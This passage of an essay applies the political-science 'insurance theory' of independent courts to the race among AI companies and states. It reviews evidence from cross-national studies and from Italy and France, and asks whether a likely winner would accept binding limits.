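# Uncertainty about who will win the AI race as a motive for binding institutions

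## The insurance theory of courts and the question it raises for AI

The insurance theory of courts seeks to explain why politicians set up independent courts that can overrule them. It holds that a party that may lose the next election benefits from limits on whoever governs, because those limits will protect it in opposition. In return, the party must accept the same limits if it wins. Political scientists developed the theory in the 1990s and 2000s, largely with new democracies in mind. *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter surveying theories of judicial independence, calls it perhaps the conventional wisdom on how independent courts arise after authoritarian rule.

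The theory may also apply to the competition to build the most capable AI systems. Several companies and states are competing, none can be sure of winning, and the winner might gain a great deal of power over the rest. Competitors that fear losing have some reason to support rules that would limit the winner. How far this reasoning carries over from courts to AI depends on the details of the theory.

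### Why a government would tolerate a court that can overrule it

Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, points out that independent courts make life harder for those who hold power, who are therefore constantly tempted to make the courts more pliable. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, shows that even in several long-established democracies, institutions unhappy with court rulings have recently tried to limit judges' independence, sometimes successfully.

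Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, state the puzzle by comparing judges with bureaucrats. Voters elect politicians to deliver policies, and politicians hire agents to carry them out. When a tax official or a ministry obstructs a policy, politicians find ways to discipline those responsible. Judges are also agents, and they can block a policy outright, yet in many countries politicians leave them alone and voters keep re-electing those politicians.

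Scholars have offered several answers. One is that independent courts let citizens sue misbehaving officials, which helps the government learn where its bureaucracy is failing. Another is pre-commitment, in which politicians bind themselves so that others will trust their promises. The insurance theory starts from the idea, roughly as Ramseyer and Rasmusen put it, that whatever a majority does to the opposition today, the opposition may do to it later.

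That argument comes from Ramseyer's *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994). He argues that politicians keep courts independent when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose some of them. A party that expects to keep winning will prefer judges it can steer.

His example of a party with little to fear was Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which governed without a break from 1955 to 1993 and whose leaders could reasonably expect to stay in power. Ramseyer and Rasmusen report that by 1993 the Japanese Supreme Court had only ever struck down legislation about half a dozen times. Almost all of its justices were recent appointees of the ruling party. Their ages also fit the argument, because party leaders picked people in their early sixties, who would reach compulsory retirement at seventy before their views had time to drift. The American presidency often changes parties, so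 presidents choose younger justices who will still be on the bench long after the other party has taken over.

None of this required the Japanese government to attack its courts openly. Ramseyer and Rasmusen remark in an earlier paper on Japan's judges, *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes* (1997), that the ideal judge for a party in power has a reputation for independence but follows the party line. A confident ruler may therefore be happy to have a court that looks independent, which is a reason to judge any such institution more by its rulings and powers than by its charter.

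### Ginsburg's two-stage game

Ramseyer's argument concerned governments deciding whether to leave existing judges alone. Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar, applied it to an earlier decision. When politicians write a constitution, they choose whether to include judicial review, which lets judges strike down laws that conflict with the constitution.

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, rejects the idea that a constitution is simply a contract in which citizens restrain their rulers. Politicians draft constitutions, citizens find it hard to organise and monitor the process, and much evidence suggests that the drafters pursue their own short-term interests. Because nothing gets into the text without the drafters' consent, any account of judicial review has to show what they gain from it.

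He models this as a two-stage game. The drafters first choose the institutions, then compete in an election that decides who governs and collects the benefits of governing. The institutions affect each party's prospects, but the result also depends on chance. The drafters are therefore choosing rules for a government they may not control.

Ginsburg then states the choice as an inequality. Drafters adopt judicial review if, and only if,

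probability of losing × cost of losing > cost of being constrained.

The left-hand side is the expected cost of defeat. The right-hand side is what Ginsburg calls "agency costs", meaning what the drafters give up by handing decisions to judges who may not decide as they would like. If the drafters expect judges to be loyal, for ideological or political reasons, these costs shrink and review looks more attractive. They can also be called the premium, as in insurance, because they are what a party gives up by being bound by the limits even if it wins.

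Insurance normally implies risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. Ginsburg gives the example of a party that would rather govern for one year with certainty than take a one-in-four chance of governing for four. Such a party will like judicial review. But he argues that his theory does not require risk aversion. A party indifferent to risk but facing the same one-in-four odds will probably be out of power, so it also gains from a check on the government. The argument strictly requires only uncertainty between the time the drafters choose the institutions and the time the institutions start to work.

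A cheap insurance policy against a disaster can be worth buying even though the insurer might go bankrupt. A court might likewise turn out to be useless, but one with a handful of judges is cheap compared with a second chamber of parliament. The court may also make the larger bargain possible. Ginsburg compares it to insurance markets, which allow people to sign contracts that would otherwise be too risky. A small party that would reject a constitution that leaves the majority unchecked may accept one that lets it challenge the majority before a judge.

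One objection is that the winner will abolish the court once it no longer needs protection. Ginsburg concedes that each party wants the bargain preserved when it signs but might try to escape it after winning. He replies that constitutions are hard to amend and that manipulating a constitutional court is politically damaging. The theory therefore requires both that parties be willing to sign and that the court remain hard to remove after the election. How hard it is to remove will vary a good deal from one country to another.

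The same motive should affect the kind of court drafters build. A party that expects to be in opposition will want to bring cases itself, so it should favour open access. It will also dislike any procedure that lets the government of the day choose the judges, because it does not expect to be in power. France offers a small example of access that serves the losing side. Constitutional amendments in 1974 gave parliamentary minorities the right to refer laws to the Constitutional Council, which only a few office-holders could do before.

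Ginsburg developed the argument in a 2003 book, *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, which examines the constitutional courts of Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia. These courts had become a real constraint on government in a region where rulers had traditionally treated law as a tool. Ginsburg argues against cultural explanations of the courts and explains them mainly by politics and interests.

In 2002 he had written that autocrats have no need for judicial review, because the uncertainty comes from elections. But Davis (2024), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, extends the theory to authoritarian rulers and argues that they become more willing to tolerate or create independent courts when they see a higher risk of losing office. If Davis is right, elections are only one source of the fear of losing power, and a coup or a palace rival may have the same effect. This matters for AI because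 no election will decide who wins the race.

### Likelihood, severity and premium

Much of the research after Ginsburg focused on how likely a government was to lose office. Epperly and Zeng (2025), in the *Supplemental information for "The Demand for Insurance"*, argue that this is only part of the calculation. A politician who expects a quiet retirement after defeat has less to insure against than one who expects prison, even if both are equally likely to lose. In their model, the decision depends on the likelihood of losing, the severity of the loss, and the premium.

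The model has three outcomes for a leader. Staying in office is worth 1, losing office and suffering punishment (prison, exile or death) is worth 0, and losing office unharmed is worth some amount *u* in between. The leader loses office with probability *l*. A leader who has lost office then faces punishment with probability *r*, which an independent court reduces to *kr*, where *k* is less than 1. The court costs *c* whatever happens. Working through the expected values, the leader should choose the independent court when

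*l* × *r* × (1 − *k*) × *u* > *c*.

Suppose the chance of losing office is 50%, the chance of punishment after a loss is 40%, the court would halve that chance, and an unharmed exit is worth 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.06. The leader will accept the court only if doing so means giving up less than 6% of the gap in value between holding office and the worst outcome. Doubling the chance of punishment would double this limit, even if the election were no closer.

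Because the formula multiplies likelihood by severity, there is little demand for protection against a loss that is near-certain but minor, or terrible but very unlikely. The term (1 − *k*) measures how much the court helps the loser, so a court that changes nothing for the loser is not worth even a small premium.

People may not multiply probability by severity as the formula does. Epperly and Zeng cite experiments in which people showed little demand for insurance against unlikely but severe losses, and more for likelier but milder ones. A decision-maker who behaved this way would neglect a small chance of catastrophe that, under the formula, is well worth insuring against.

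What counts as severe also varies. Dixon and Ginsburg (2017) distinguish insurance of power, policy and the person in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*. A losing party may fear, respectively, that it will never again get a fair chance to compete, that the winner will reverse its programme, or that its leaders will end up in court.

*Judges and Politicians* argues that insurance theorists pay too little attention to the benefits of a compliant court, which also vary. In regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, a weak government may need friendly judges more than a strong one does, because their rulings can help to keep the opposition out. Fear of defeat then gives a government conflicting motives, since it wants both protection in case it loses and every available means of avoiding a loss.

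### Who wants limits and who has to agree

A simplified example shows how Ginsburg's inequality applies to a negotiation. Suppose that losing would do a party 40 units of harm, measured in whatever it cares about, that the constraint would do it 10 units of harm, and that the constraint would prevent all the harm from losing. The party signs when its chance of losing, multiplied by 40, is more than 10, which means a chance above 25%.

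Take two rivals, A and B, with the same stakes. One of them will win, so A's chance of losing equals B's chance of winning.

| A's chance of winning | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Who signs at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | Both |
| 60% | 16 | 24 | Both |
| 70% | 12 | 28 | Both |
| 80% | 8 | 32 | B only |
| 90% | 4 | 36 | B only |

Both sides sign a deal only while each has between a 25% and a 75% chance of winning, so the race does not have to be even.

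The party most likely to lose wants limits the most, so B's interest in them grows down the whole table. But an agreement requires every party with a veto to fear losing enough to accept limits, and A no longer does once its chance of winning reaches somewhere between 70% and 80%. The two expected losses always add up to 40, so as A pulls ahead, the demand for protection shifts to B, which cannot obtain it alone. Calls for rules from the weaker side are therefore weak evidence that rules will follow.

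The width of the range depends on how much the loser stands to lose and how much of that loss the constraint removes. If the loss were 200 instead of 40, a 5% chance of losing would be enough to justify signing, so even a favourite with a 90% chance of winning would sign. If the constraint removed only half of the original loss of 40, each side would sign only if its chance of losing were above 50%. That cannot be true of both rivals, so they would not reach a deal however close the race was. Rivals may therefore refuse to join a weak institution because it would give the loser too little protection.

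The example also counts the full premium for both sides, as Epperly and Zeng's model does. In many cases a party bears the premium mainly when it wins, since limits on the government barely restrict the opposition. Counting it only for the winner lowers the threshold from 25% to 20% and widens the range to between 20% and 80%. The favourite still rejects the limits before the result is certain.

With three or more parties, only the upper limit on a party's chance of winning matters. If A has a 60% chance of winning and two others have 20% each, all three sign, because each has at least a 40% chance of losing. The two-party case has a 25% floor only because a party below 25% faces a rival above the 75% ceiling.

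### The AI race

The AI race is the competition to be first to build AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people now do. A contender is a company or state with a real chance of winning. The companies include Chinese developers and American ones such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The governments of the United States and China are also contenders, since each can direct money, computer chips and legal powers towards the developers on its territory.

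Winning the AI race could mean several things. In the mildest case, a company takes most of a very large market and its rivals shrink or sell themselves. A state might gain faster economic growth and better weapons than its adversaries. In the most extreme case, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It could then set terms that the others, possibly including governments if the winner were a company, could not practically refuse. Losing would be far worse in some of these cases than in others, so the amount of insurance worth having also varies greatly.

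In most industries a lead of a few months means little, because competitors catch up. AI may differ if AI systems can do a large part of AI research. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and its newest system doubles the speed of its research. During the six months its rival needs to reach the same point, the leader makes what would once have been twelve months of progress, so its lead grows from six months' work to twelve. If the better systems speed up research again, the gap grows again. This pattern could break if the rival copies or steals the leader's methods, research runs short of chips, or further improvements become harder to find. A contender still has to allow for the possibility that a small lead will become permanent.

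The contenders in the AI race correspond roughly to the drafters in Ginsburg's game, and the race to the election. The court corresponds to a binding institution, meaning a court, treaty body, shared project or technical control that limits the winner and that the winner cannot easily undo. This last condition corresponds to the difficulty of amending the constitution in Ginsburg's account. The insurance motive is then a contender's wish to limit whoever wins because it may lose, and the premium is what it would give up under those limits if it won.

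A leading company can't necessarily veto a limit on AI, because a government can pass laws that bind the companies on its territory without their consent. No authority stands above the United States and China in the same way, so a limit that covers both needs the consent of both. Fear of losing can also push a contender away from binding institutions, as it does the weak governments in *Judges and Politicians*. The contender may race harder instead of negotiating.

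A contender's lead is measured here by its probability of winning, which may be quite different from its position on current tests of AI systems. A developer with the best system today might have only a 40% chance of finishing first, and it should still want insurance by the arithmetic above. A developer that had found a way to automate its own research might have a 90% chance, even if its published results looked ordinary. It would have lost most of its reason to sign, perhaps without its rivals knowing.

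The question for AI is whether the insurance motive fades as a lead becomes clear, and how early. With a loss of 40 and a premium of 10, the leader withdraws when its chance of winning reaches 75%, while its rival still has one chance in four. A more severe loss would delay the withdrawal, and a higher premium would bring it forward.

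## Tests of the theory across countries

Researchers have tested the insurance theory on large samples of countries since the early 2000s, and their results conflict, partly because they have studied two different decisions. Drafters decide whether to create a court that can overrule the government, and every later government decides whether to leave that court's judges alone and obey their rulings. AI contenders would similarly decide whether to sign an agreement and then whether to keep it.

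Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of the constitutions in force provide for judicial review, including those of many countries that are not democracies. But the text of a constitution seems to restrain governments very little. Aydin (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, compared 97 democracies and found that constitutional guarantees, such as protected salaries for judges, did not significantly predict experts' ratings of how independent the courts were in practice.

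### Creating a court

Ginsburg tested his theory on eighteen post-communist countries. Almost all post-communist countries had adopted a constitutional court, so he compared the courts' designs by recording the number of judges, the length of their terms, and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases. In his view, larger courts with longer terms and open access are better at catching a government that breaks the constitutional bargain.

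He measured political uncertainty by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs in the legislature. A narrow gap suggests that no party could be confident of governing, so the insurance theory predicts weaker courts where the gap is wide. The pre-commitment theory predicts stronger courts there, because small parties need more reassurance before they strike a bargain with a dominant one.

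The table restates his coefficients for a gap ten percentage points wider. The t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error. In a sample this size, a coefficient is significant if its t-statistic is above about 2.1 or below about -2.1.

| Feature of the court | Change when the gap is 10 points wider | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 1.0 fewer | −2.30 |
| Length of term | 0.3 years shorter | −1.22 |
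| Open access | 7 percentage points less likely | −1.03 |
| Index of all three | 0.65 lower | −2.47 |

Every coefficient has the sign the insurance theory predicts, but only the results for court size and the index are statistically significant. Those two results are also fragile. On Ginsburg's published figures, the seat gap accounts for about a quarter of the variation in court size, and leaving out the Czech Republic alone weakens the t-statistic for court size to about −1.98.

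The measures are rough too. Ginsburg mostly had to take the seat gap from the first election after the constitution, although the drafters could only guess at that result. He treated life terms as eleven years, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The number of judges is a doubtful sign of a court's strength, since governments sometimes add judges to bring a court under control. The regressions also don't account for other explanations, such as a country's wealth or legal tradition.

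Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, used a far larger sample, covering 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Their statistical model compares each country with itself at other times, which controls for permanent differences between countries, and it allows adoption in one country to influence adoption in another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of judicial review, but no general evidence for the influence of ideas, federalism or international norms.

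This is the best statistical support for the theory as an account of why countries create courts. However, Ginsburg and Versteeg's measure of electoral politics, again the seat gap between the two largest parties, may reflect more than the fear of losing. They note that it also reflects whether a country is a democracy. When a one-party state holds its first contested elections, the gap usually shrinks sharply, and the country often writes a new constitution at about the same time. The new court might be insurance against losing, or just one of the things countries adopt when they become democracies.

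Kim and Nolette (2023), in *The Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts*, reach a different conclusion. They studied 172 countries from 1947 to 2019, a period with 80 adoptions of a specialised constitutional court, which has sole power to review laws. They estimated how various factors change the yearly rate at which countries without such a court acquire one. They also recorded when each court began work, whereas Ginsburg and Versteeg relied on constitutional texts. For South Korea, for example, the text-based data show a constitutional court from 1948, although the present court dates from 1988.

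In their main model, the seat gap has no significant effect. When they instead use the date of the constitutional text, as Ginsburg and Versteeg did, the effect is significant but opposite to what the theory predicts: dominant parties are more likely to adopt a court.

Legal tradition is one of two other factors that matter a great deal in their results. Countries with a common-law system, the tradition that began in England, acquire specialised constitutional courts at a rate 83% lower than civil-law countries do. Common-law judges hear all kinds of cases and rely heavily on precedent, so a separate court would take political questions away from them and might contradict their existing rulings. Civil-law countries often have separate high courts already, so another fits in easily.

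The other factor is the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts attached to the Council of Europe. It advises governments on drafts, meets the people writing constitutions and holds seminars. Its members have tended to favour specialised courts. Kim and Nolette estimate that countries acquire such courts at about twenty times the usual rate after the commission has engaged with them.

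That number is probably too high an estimate of the commission's influence. Kim and Nolette count the commission as engaged when, among other things, it gives an opinion on a draft law to set up a constitutional court. A government that has drafted such a law is already most of the way to creating a court. They try to correct for this statistically and report that the result holds, but a country's wish for a court is hard to separate from its request for help in designing one.

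Their study also concerns the form of judicial review more than the decision to accept limits. A common-law country can give losing parties the same protection by letting its ordinary courts strike down laws. The null result for the seat gap therefore doesn't refute the insurance theory, but it weakens Ginsburg and Versteeg's claim, especially since Kim and Nolette found no support even with a text-based measure.

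The legal scholar Ran Hirschl offers an explanation much closer to insurance. *Judges and Politicians* summarises his "hegemonic preservation" thesis as the claim that politicians accept institutions that limit their power to keep their policies in force after they leave office. In Israel, for example, a secular elite of European Jewish origin dominated politics for decades. It faced real competition from the late 1970s, followed by the rise of an ultra-orthodox party and mass immigration from the former Soviet Union. In 1992 secular politicians passed two Basic Laws that protected civil rights and, on Ginsburg's account, empowered the Supreme Court to strike down legislation.

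Ginsburg treats this as insurance, but the motive differs from that of a party that might win or lose, which wants a court that will treat it fairly either way. An elite that expects to decline wants judges who share its values, and its rivals have good reason to refuse them. Both accounts predict stronger courts as competition grows, so a regression on seat gaps can't distinguish between them. The difference would matter in a negotiation over AI, because a contender that expects to fall behind may propose rules that suit its own strengths and present them as protection for everyone.

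### Respecting a court

Epperly and Zeng, whose model of likelihood, severity and premium was described earlier, tested the theory on how governments treat existing courts. Their sample has more than 2,200 yearly observations of 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006. Their outcome is an index that combines eight existing measures of how independently courts behave.

To capture severity, they calculated the share of a country's leaders since the Second World War who went to prison, into exile or to their deaths after leaving office. In 1970 this was more than 60% in Venezuela, 12.5% in Costa Rica and zero in India. They then multiplied it by political competition:

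demand for insurance = competition × (1 + share of former leaders punished).

Competition runs from 0, where the opposition holds no seats, towards 1, where a single opposition party holds all of them. If competition is 0.4, demand is 0.4 in a country that has never punished a former leader and 0.8 in one that has punished all of them. Adding 1 to the share of former leaders punished keeps demand from falling to zero just because no leader has been punished yet.

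Epperly and Zeng compared each country with itself over time and found that courts were more independent when demand was higher. The result barely changed when they controlled for national income and the age of the democracy. They also report that the combined measure fits the data better than competition alone, which supports their view that severity matters. But in 57% of their observations no former leader had suffered punishment, so the combined measure was identical to competition alone. They could not measure the premium, so they treated it as constant.

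A more serious problem is that cause and effect may run the other way. A weak court makes it easier to jail a former president, so a history of punishment may partly result from dependent judges. Epperly and Zeng try to solve this with instruments, which are variables that shift the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through it. If courts still respond to the part of demand that the instrument predicts, reverse causation becomes a less likely explanation.

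The study used separate instruments for the two halves of its measure. For the chance of losing office, it used non-tax government income, namely oil production and, in a further model, foreign aid. Such income helps a government stay in power by letting it spend without taxing voters. For the severity of losing, it used the share of former leaders punished in neighbouring countries, on the assumption that a president who sees a neighbouring leader imprisoned will worry more about life after office. The effect remained large with these instruments. Moving from the lower quartile of demand to the upper quartile, from 0.37 to 0.57, raised judicial independence by about one standard deviation.

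The instruments are ingenious but not very convincing. Oil may affect courts in other ways, for example because a government funded by oil has less need to reassure private investors with impartial judges. Aid may do so too, since some donors pay for judicial reform. Neighbouring countries also influence each other's institutions directly. Kim and Nolette found that countries were much more likely to acquire a constitutional court when others in their region had one, and something similar could be true of how governments treat judges.

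The statistical checks don't settle the matter either. Epperly and Zeng tested whether their two combined instruments are consistent with each other and report a p-value of 0.08. A low value would count against the instruments, so they pass narrowly. Both instruments also contain the same information about neighbours, so the test could easily miss a fault in that information. Epperly and Zeng establish a fairly robust association between competition, danger and independent courts, but they don't establish that fear of losing causes governments to respect judges.

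A government that faces a strong opposition in parliament may fear defeat, but it may also lack the votes to attack a court. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* (Boston, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) develops the second explanation, which does not require politicians to protect courts as insurance against losing power. When a legislature is too divided to pass laws, people take their demands to the courts, and the same divisions prevent legislators from punishing judges. The paper's American example is the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred federal recognition of same-sex marriages. Democrats had promised to oppose it and held large majorities from 2009 to 2011, but they did not repeal it. The Supreme Court struck down parts of it in 2013.

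Boston and colleagues tested whether political competition makes courts more independent, using data from 44 democracies. Courts were more independent where legislators were spread across more parties and where seats changed hands more often. To test the insurance theory, they measured how far an election changed the parties' shares of the legislature, and found no detectable effect. That test was weak, with only 55 observations from 14 European countries, and they do not treat it as evidence against the theory. It also measured how much power shifted, while the theory is about what politicians expected beforehand. The findings on divided legislatures are a bigger problem for the theory, because they show how competition could protect judges even if no politician cared about being in opposition.

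Judges themselves may also respond to political competition. *Judges and Politicians* describes the political scientist Gretchen Helmke's research on Argentina's Supreme Court, whose justices tended to rule against governments that were weak and about to leave office. The justices feared retribution from the next government and wanted to distance themselves from the current one. An index based on court behaviour would count these rulings as independence, although the outgoing government had done nothing to grant it.

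### When fear of losing harms courts

Aydin asked whether competition between parties has the same effect on judicial independence everywhere. She averaged data from 2000 to 2008 for each of 97 democracies. She measured judicial independence with a World Economic Forum survey of experts about political influence on judges in their own countries. She measured competition by the seat gap between the two leading parties, and the level of democracy by Freedom House scores for civil liberties, excluding the parts on courts and elections.

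In her results, the effect of competition on judicial independence reverses as the level of democracy falls. For a country at 0.9 on the 0-to-1 democracy scale, her model predicts that independence rises from about 4 to 7 out of 10 as competition goes from its lowest level to its highest. For a country at 0.2, independence falls from about 6 to 2. The positive effect is statistically significant only above roughly 0.8 on the scale and the negative effect only below 0.3, so the data show no clear effect for countries in between.

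Aydin's explanation is that a ruler who fears losing may use the court to stay in power. A friendly judge can disqualify an opponent or bankrupt an opposition newspaper. This does most damage where parties are young and depend on a single leader. In an established democracy, the same ruling would do less harm to the opposition, and voters would be more likely to hear about it and punish the government. In Ecuador in 2004, President Lucio Gutiérrez, who had just survived an impeachment attempt, and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges. Protests followed when the new judges dropped charges against two former presidents, and Congress removed Gutiérrez in 2005.

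These numbers call for caution, partly because experts' opinions of courts may reflect their opinion of the country as a whole. Aydin compares countries with each other rather than over time, and she acknowledges that she can't rule out reverse causation. Only 13 of the 97 countries had competition below the midpoint of her scale, so the predictions for uncompetitive countries rest on few cases. Her definition of democracy is also loose enough to include Cameroon, which has the lowest score in her sample. The harmful effect may therefore occur mainly in regimes that hold elections but have few other protections for an opposition.

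Maria Popova, who wrote *Judges and Politicians*, observed this kind of pressure more directly. In *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, her theory of strategic pressure holds that insecure rulers seek favourable rulings in more cases than secure ones do. She tested this on Ukraine and Russia in the early 2000s, when Ukraine's elections were clearly more competitive.

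*The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts in the Provision of Free and Fair Elections* examines lawsuits over whether candidates could stand in the parliamentary elections of 2002 in Ukraine and 2003 in Russia. The data cover all candidates for single-member districts. At least 134 of the 3,084 candidates in Ukraine and 118 of the 3,018 in Russia went to court over registration. Many of them were serious contenders, and 18% of the eventual winners in each country had been involved in such a case. In St Petersburg, a court removed a front-runner from the ballot because he had claimed to have two university degrees but had only one.

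The electoral laws in the two countries were similar, so Popova could compare how judges applied them. She estimated how candidates' chances of winning in court varied with their political affiliation, controlling for their strength and how competitive their districts were. Pro-government candidates often broke the rules on using state resources, so impartial judges should have ruled against them more often than against others. This did not happen in either country, and the bias in favour of pro-government candidates was larger in Ukraine, where the government had more to fear.

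A comparison of two countries leaves room for other explanations. Popova acknowledges in *Politicians' Capacity to Pressure the Courts* that theories based on institutions also predict less bias in Russia, because its judges had better formal protection from politicians. The smaller bias in Russia may also mean only that the government needed less help from judges. That would still fit her theory, but it would be a weak form of independence that could disappear as soon as an election became close.

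These findings can be partly reconciled with Ginsburg's. *Judges and Politicians* points out that most insurance theories concern constitutional courts, whose rulings bind future governments. A ruling on whether one candidate may stand next month does little to restrain the next government, but it may decide who forms that government. An insecure ruler might therefore support a strong constitutional court as protection after a defeat, while pressing local judges to help prevent one.

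Fear of losing gives contenders a reason to support an institution that will limit whoever wins. If the institution can also affect who wins, the same fear also gives them a reason to seek control of it. An AI agreement could easily create an institution with both powers. For example, a body that licenses new AI systems might restrain the eventual winner, but it could also delay one contender's system while approving another's.

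## What happened to courts once a winner was clear

To see how a party treats a court once it knows whether it will govern, it helps to follow particular parties from the constitutional bargain through the election that settled the question. Comparisons across many countries can show whether courts tend to be stronger where elections are close, but they reveal much less about how a party's behavior changes. If parties wanted a court because they feared losing, the winner should lose interest in it and the loser should start to defend it.

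A court can remain unharmed after the winner loses interest in it if, as Ginsburg argues, the constitution is hard to amend. Whether the winner still wants the court and whether the court survives are therefore separate questions, and some of the cases below are evidence about only one of them.

### Italy, 1946 to 1956

Italians elected a Constituent Assembly in June 1946. The Christian Democrats won 35% of the vote and the Socialists and Communists together won just under 40%, so neither side could be confident of governing under the new constitution. According to Ginsburg's theory, both sides had good reason to want a strong court, but only the Christian Democrats wanted one.

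Nearly everyone in the Assembly wanted a constitution that ordinary laws could not override, because the Fascist regime had easily adapted the old one. Giovanni Leone, a Christian Democrat, argued that this protection would be illusory unless some body enforced it. He and Piero Calamandrei, a jurist from a small party of the non-Marxist left, drafted plans for a court. The Communist leader, Palmiro Togliatti, replied in March 1947 that such guarantees were inspired by fear that a majority representing working people might win and start changing the country. *The Political Origins of Constitutional Courts* (Pasquino and Billi, 2009) reproduces the speech. Togliatti disapproved of the insurance motive but described it fairly.

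The left's refusal of the same protection is harder to explain. Pasquale Pasquino, who wrote the collection's chapter on Italy, gives two reasons. First, the left thought it might win the coming election and did not want judges in its way, as the insurance theory would predict. Second, Socialists and Communists believed that only voters could judge an elected parliament, and they opposed referendums on similar grounds. Some elderly liberals, including the philosopher Benedetto Croce, also opposed the court, although they led a small group with little prospect of governing alone. *Bargaining Constitutional Design in Italy* (2010) attributes the left's early opposition to ideology and uses insurance to explain only its later behaviour.

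The Assembly approved the constitution in December 1947 by 453 votes to 62. The text created the court and listed its powers, but left much of its procedure to later laws. The Assembly passed one of these laws, on who could bring cases, in February 1948 and left the rest to the next parliament.

The Christian Democrats won the election of April 1948 with 48.5% of the vote and a majority in the lower house. The joint list of Communists and Socialists won 31%. *Liberal democracy in Italy*, by Caruso and Piccirilli, describes how Italy's alignment with the United States then helped keep both parties out of government. The left now faced a long exclusion from power, so the limits imposed by a working court would fall entirely on the Christian Democrats.

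They left the court only partly set up, which required no vote, and did not try to abolish it. In *The Implementation of the Italian Constitution*, Adams and Barile (1953) found that large parts of the constitution were still ineffective four and a half years after it took effect, and blamed Parliament's inaction. A bill on the court had passed the lower house for the second time in July 1952 but still had to go to the Senate.

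Parliament completed the legislation in 1953. It then had to elect five of the fifteen judges by a three-fifths majority, and the parties took until 1955 to agree on them. According to the Italian Constitutional Court's history, the first hearing was on 23 April 1956. Thirty criminal judges had questioned a 1931 law that required police permission to hand out leaflets or put up posters. The government's lawyer argued that the court could review only laws passed since 1948, which would have exempted most Fascist-era legislation. The court disagreed and struck down the 1931 law. The delay had therefore benefited the government, whose police had kept these powers for eight years.

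Calamandrei called the delay obstruction by the majority. Later scholars have found that too harsh, and the timing does not perfectly fit the insurance theory. The left had also opposed the court, so at first neither half of Parliament was in a hurry. The Christian Democrats passed the missing laws shortly before they lost their majority. In the same months they pushed through an electoral law that, according to the American magazine Time, would give 64% of the seats in the lower house to any coalition with more than half the votes. Some historians have guessed that the Christian Democrats stopped obstructing the court because they expected this law to give them a safe majority. Other historians doubt this explanation, which would count against the insurance theory. The Christian Democrats' coalition narrowly missed half the votes in June 1953, and a parliament that no single party controlled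 chose the first judges.

The left's change of mind is better evidence. Pasquino attributes it partly to years of watching others govern without restraint, as the theory predicts, and partly to the court's record of protecting rights the left cared about. *Bargaining Constitutional Design in Italy* similarly finds that once the left was in opposition, it began to champion the court.

The Italian delay shows a risk for AI agreements. If contenders agree to create an inspectorate but leave its staff, budget and procedures for later, the winner can keep it from ever opening without formally breaking the agreement.

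### France, 1958 to 2008

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 during the crisis over Algeria, and about four-fifths of voters approved his constitution that September. He had little reason to expect to be in opposition, and the Constitutional Council it created was correspondingly weak. Only the president, the prime minister and the heads of the two houses of parliament could refer an ordinary law to the council, and the drafters explicitly refused to let it test laws against the constitution's preamble, which refers to basic rights.

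Confidence is only one possible explanation for the weak council. Michel Troper, who wrote the French chapter in Pasquino and Billi, points out that the French had distrusted government by judges since the Revolution. A less popular leader might therefore have created a weak council too.

In 1971, the Council increased its own powers by relying on the constitution's preamble to strike down part of a law on associations. Its archives show that the members mostly discussed whether the law violated freedom of association, not whether they were entitled to enforce that freedom. No party had bargained for these new powers, so the insurance theory can't explain them.

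The idea that uncertainty about who will win motivates binding institutions fits France's 1974 reform of its Constitutional Council much better than it fits the previous step. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing won the presidency that year with 50.8% of the vote, and his party was much smaller than the Gaullist party he relied on in parliament. He could easily lose the next parliamentary election and face a left-wing majority committed to taking over large companies. A presidential veto would have protected him more directly, but Louis XVI's use of one had discredited the idea. Giscard instead proposed that any sixty members of either house could refer a law to the Council. He also wanted the Council to be able to examine laws on its own initiative, but parliament rejected this.

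The left opposed the amendment, and in 1981 it won both the presidency and a majority in the lower house. Opposition members referred its nationalisation law to the Council, which accepted the nationalisations but made the government pay the owners more. Giscard had wanted the amendment to protect his own side, but the left used the same procedure after the right returned to power in 1986 and began to privatise companies.

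The Socialists did not attack the Council in 1981, but they had limited means of doing so. A constitutional amendment would ordinarily have needed the consent of the Senate, where the right had a majority. They also had less need to attack the Council, because a party that stays in power can change it by waiting. A third of its nine appointed members are replaced every three years, and the president and the head of the lower house each choose one of the three. The Socialists even proposed, under President Mitterrand, letting people challenge laws already in force.

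Nicolas Sarkozy, a president of the right, carried out that reform in 2008. Troper does not consider this insurance, because Sarkozy's majority did not expect to lose. He argues that the president wanted to look liberal, needed some Socialist votes for a wider package of amendments, and hoped to rein in ordinary judges who were setting aside laws that conflicted with treaties. Sarkozy also had little to fear from the Council's existing members. He still lost the next election, so a leader's confidence may be a poor guide to its real chances of winning.

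Pasquino thinks the insurance theory generalises too much from the French reform of 1974. His criticism seems fair about motives, since that was the only French reform that clearly came from a fear of losing. But the Constitutional Council outlasted several changes of government, whatever the reasons for its powers.

### Hungary and Poland

Hungary's constitutional court dates from 1989, when the ruling Communists and several opposition groups negotiated a transition without knowing who would win the first free election. Fidesz, then a small liberal party of young people, took part in the talks. The court they created was unusually strong. Anyone could ask it to review a law, even one that did not affect them. But two-thirds of a single-chamber parliament could amend the constitution, and with it the court's powers.

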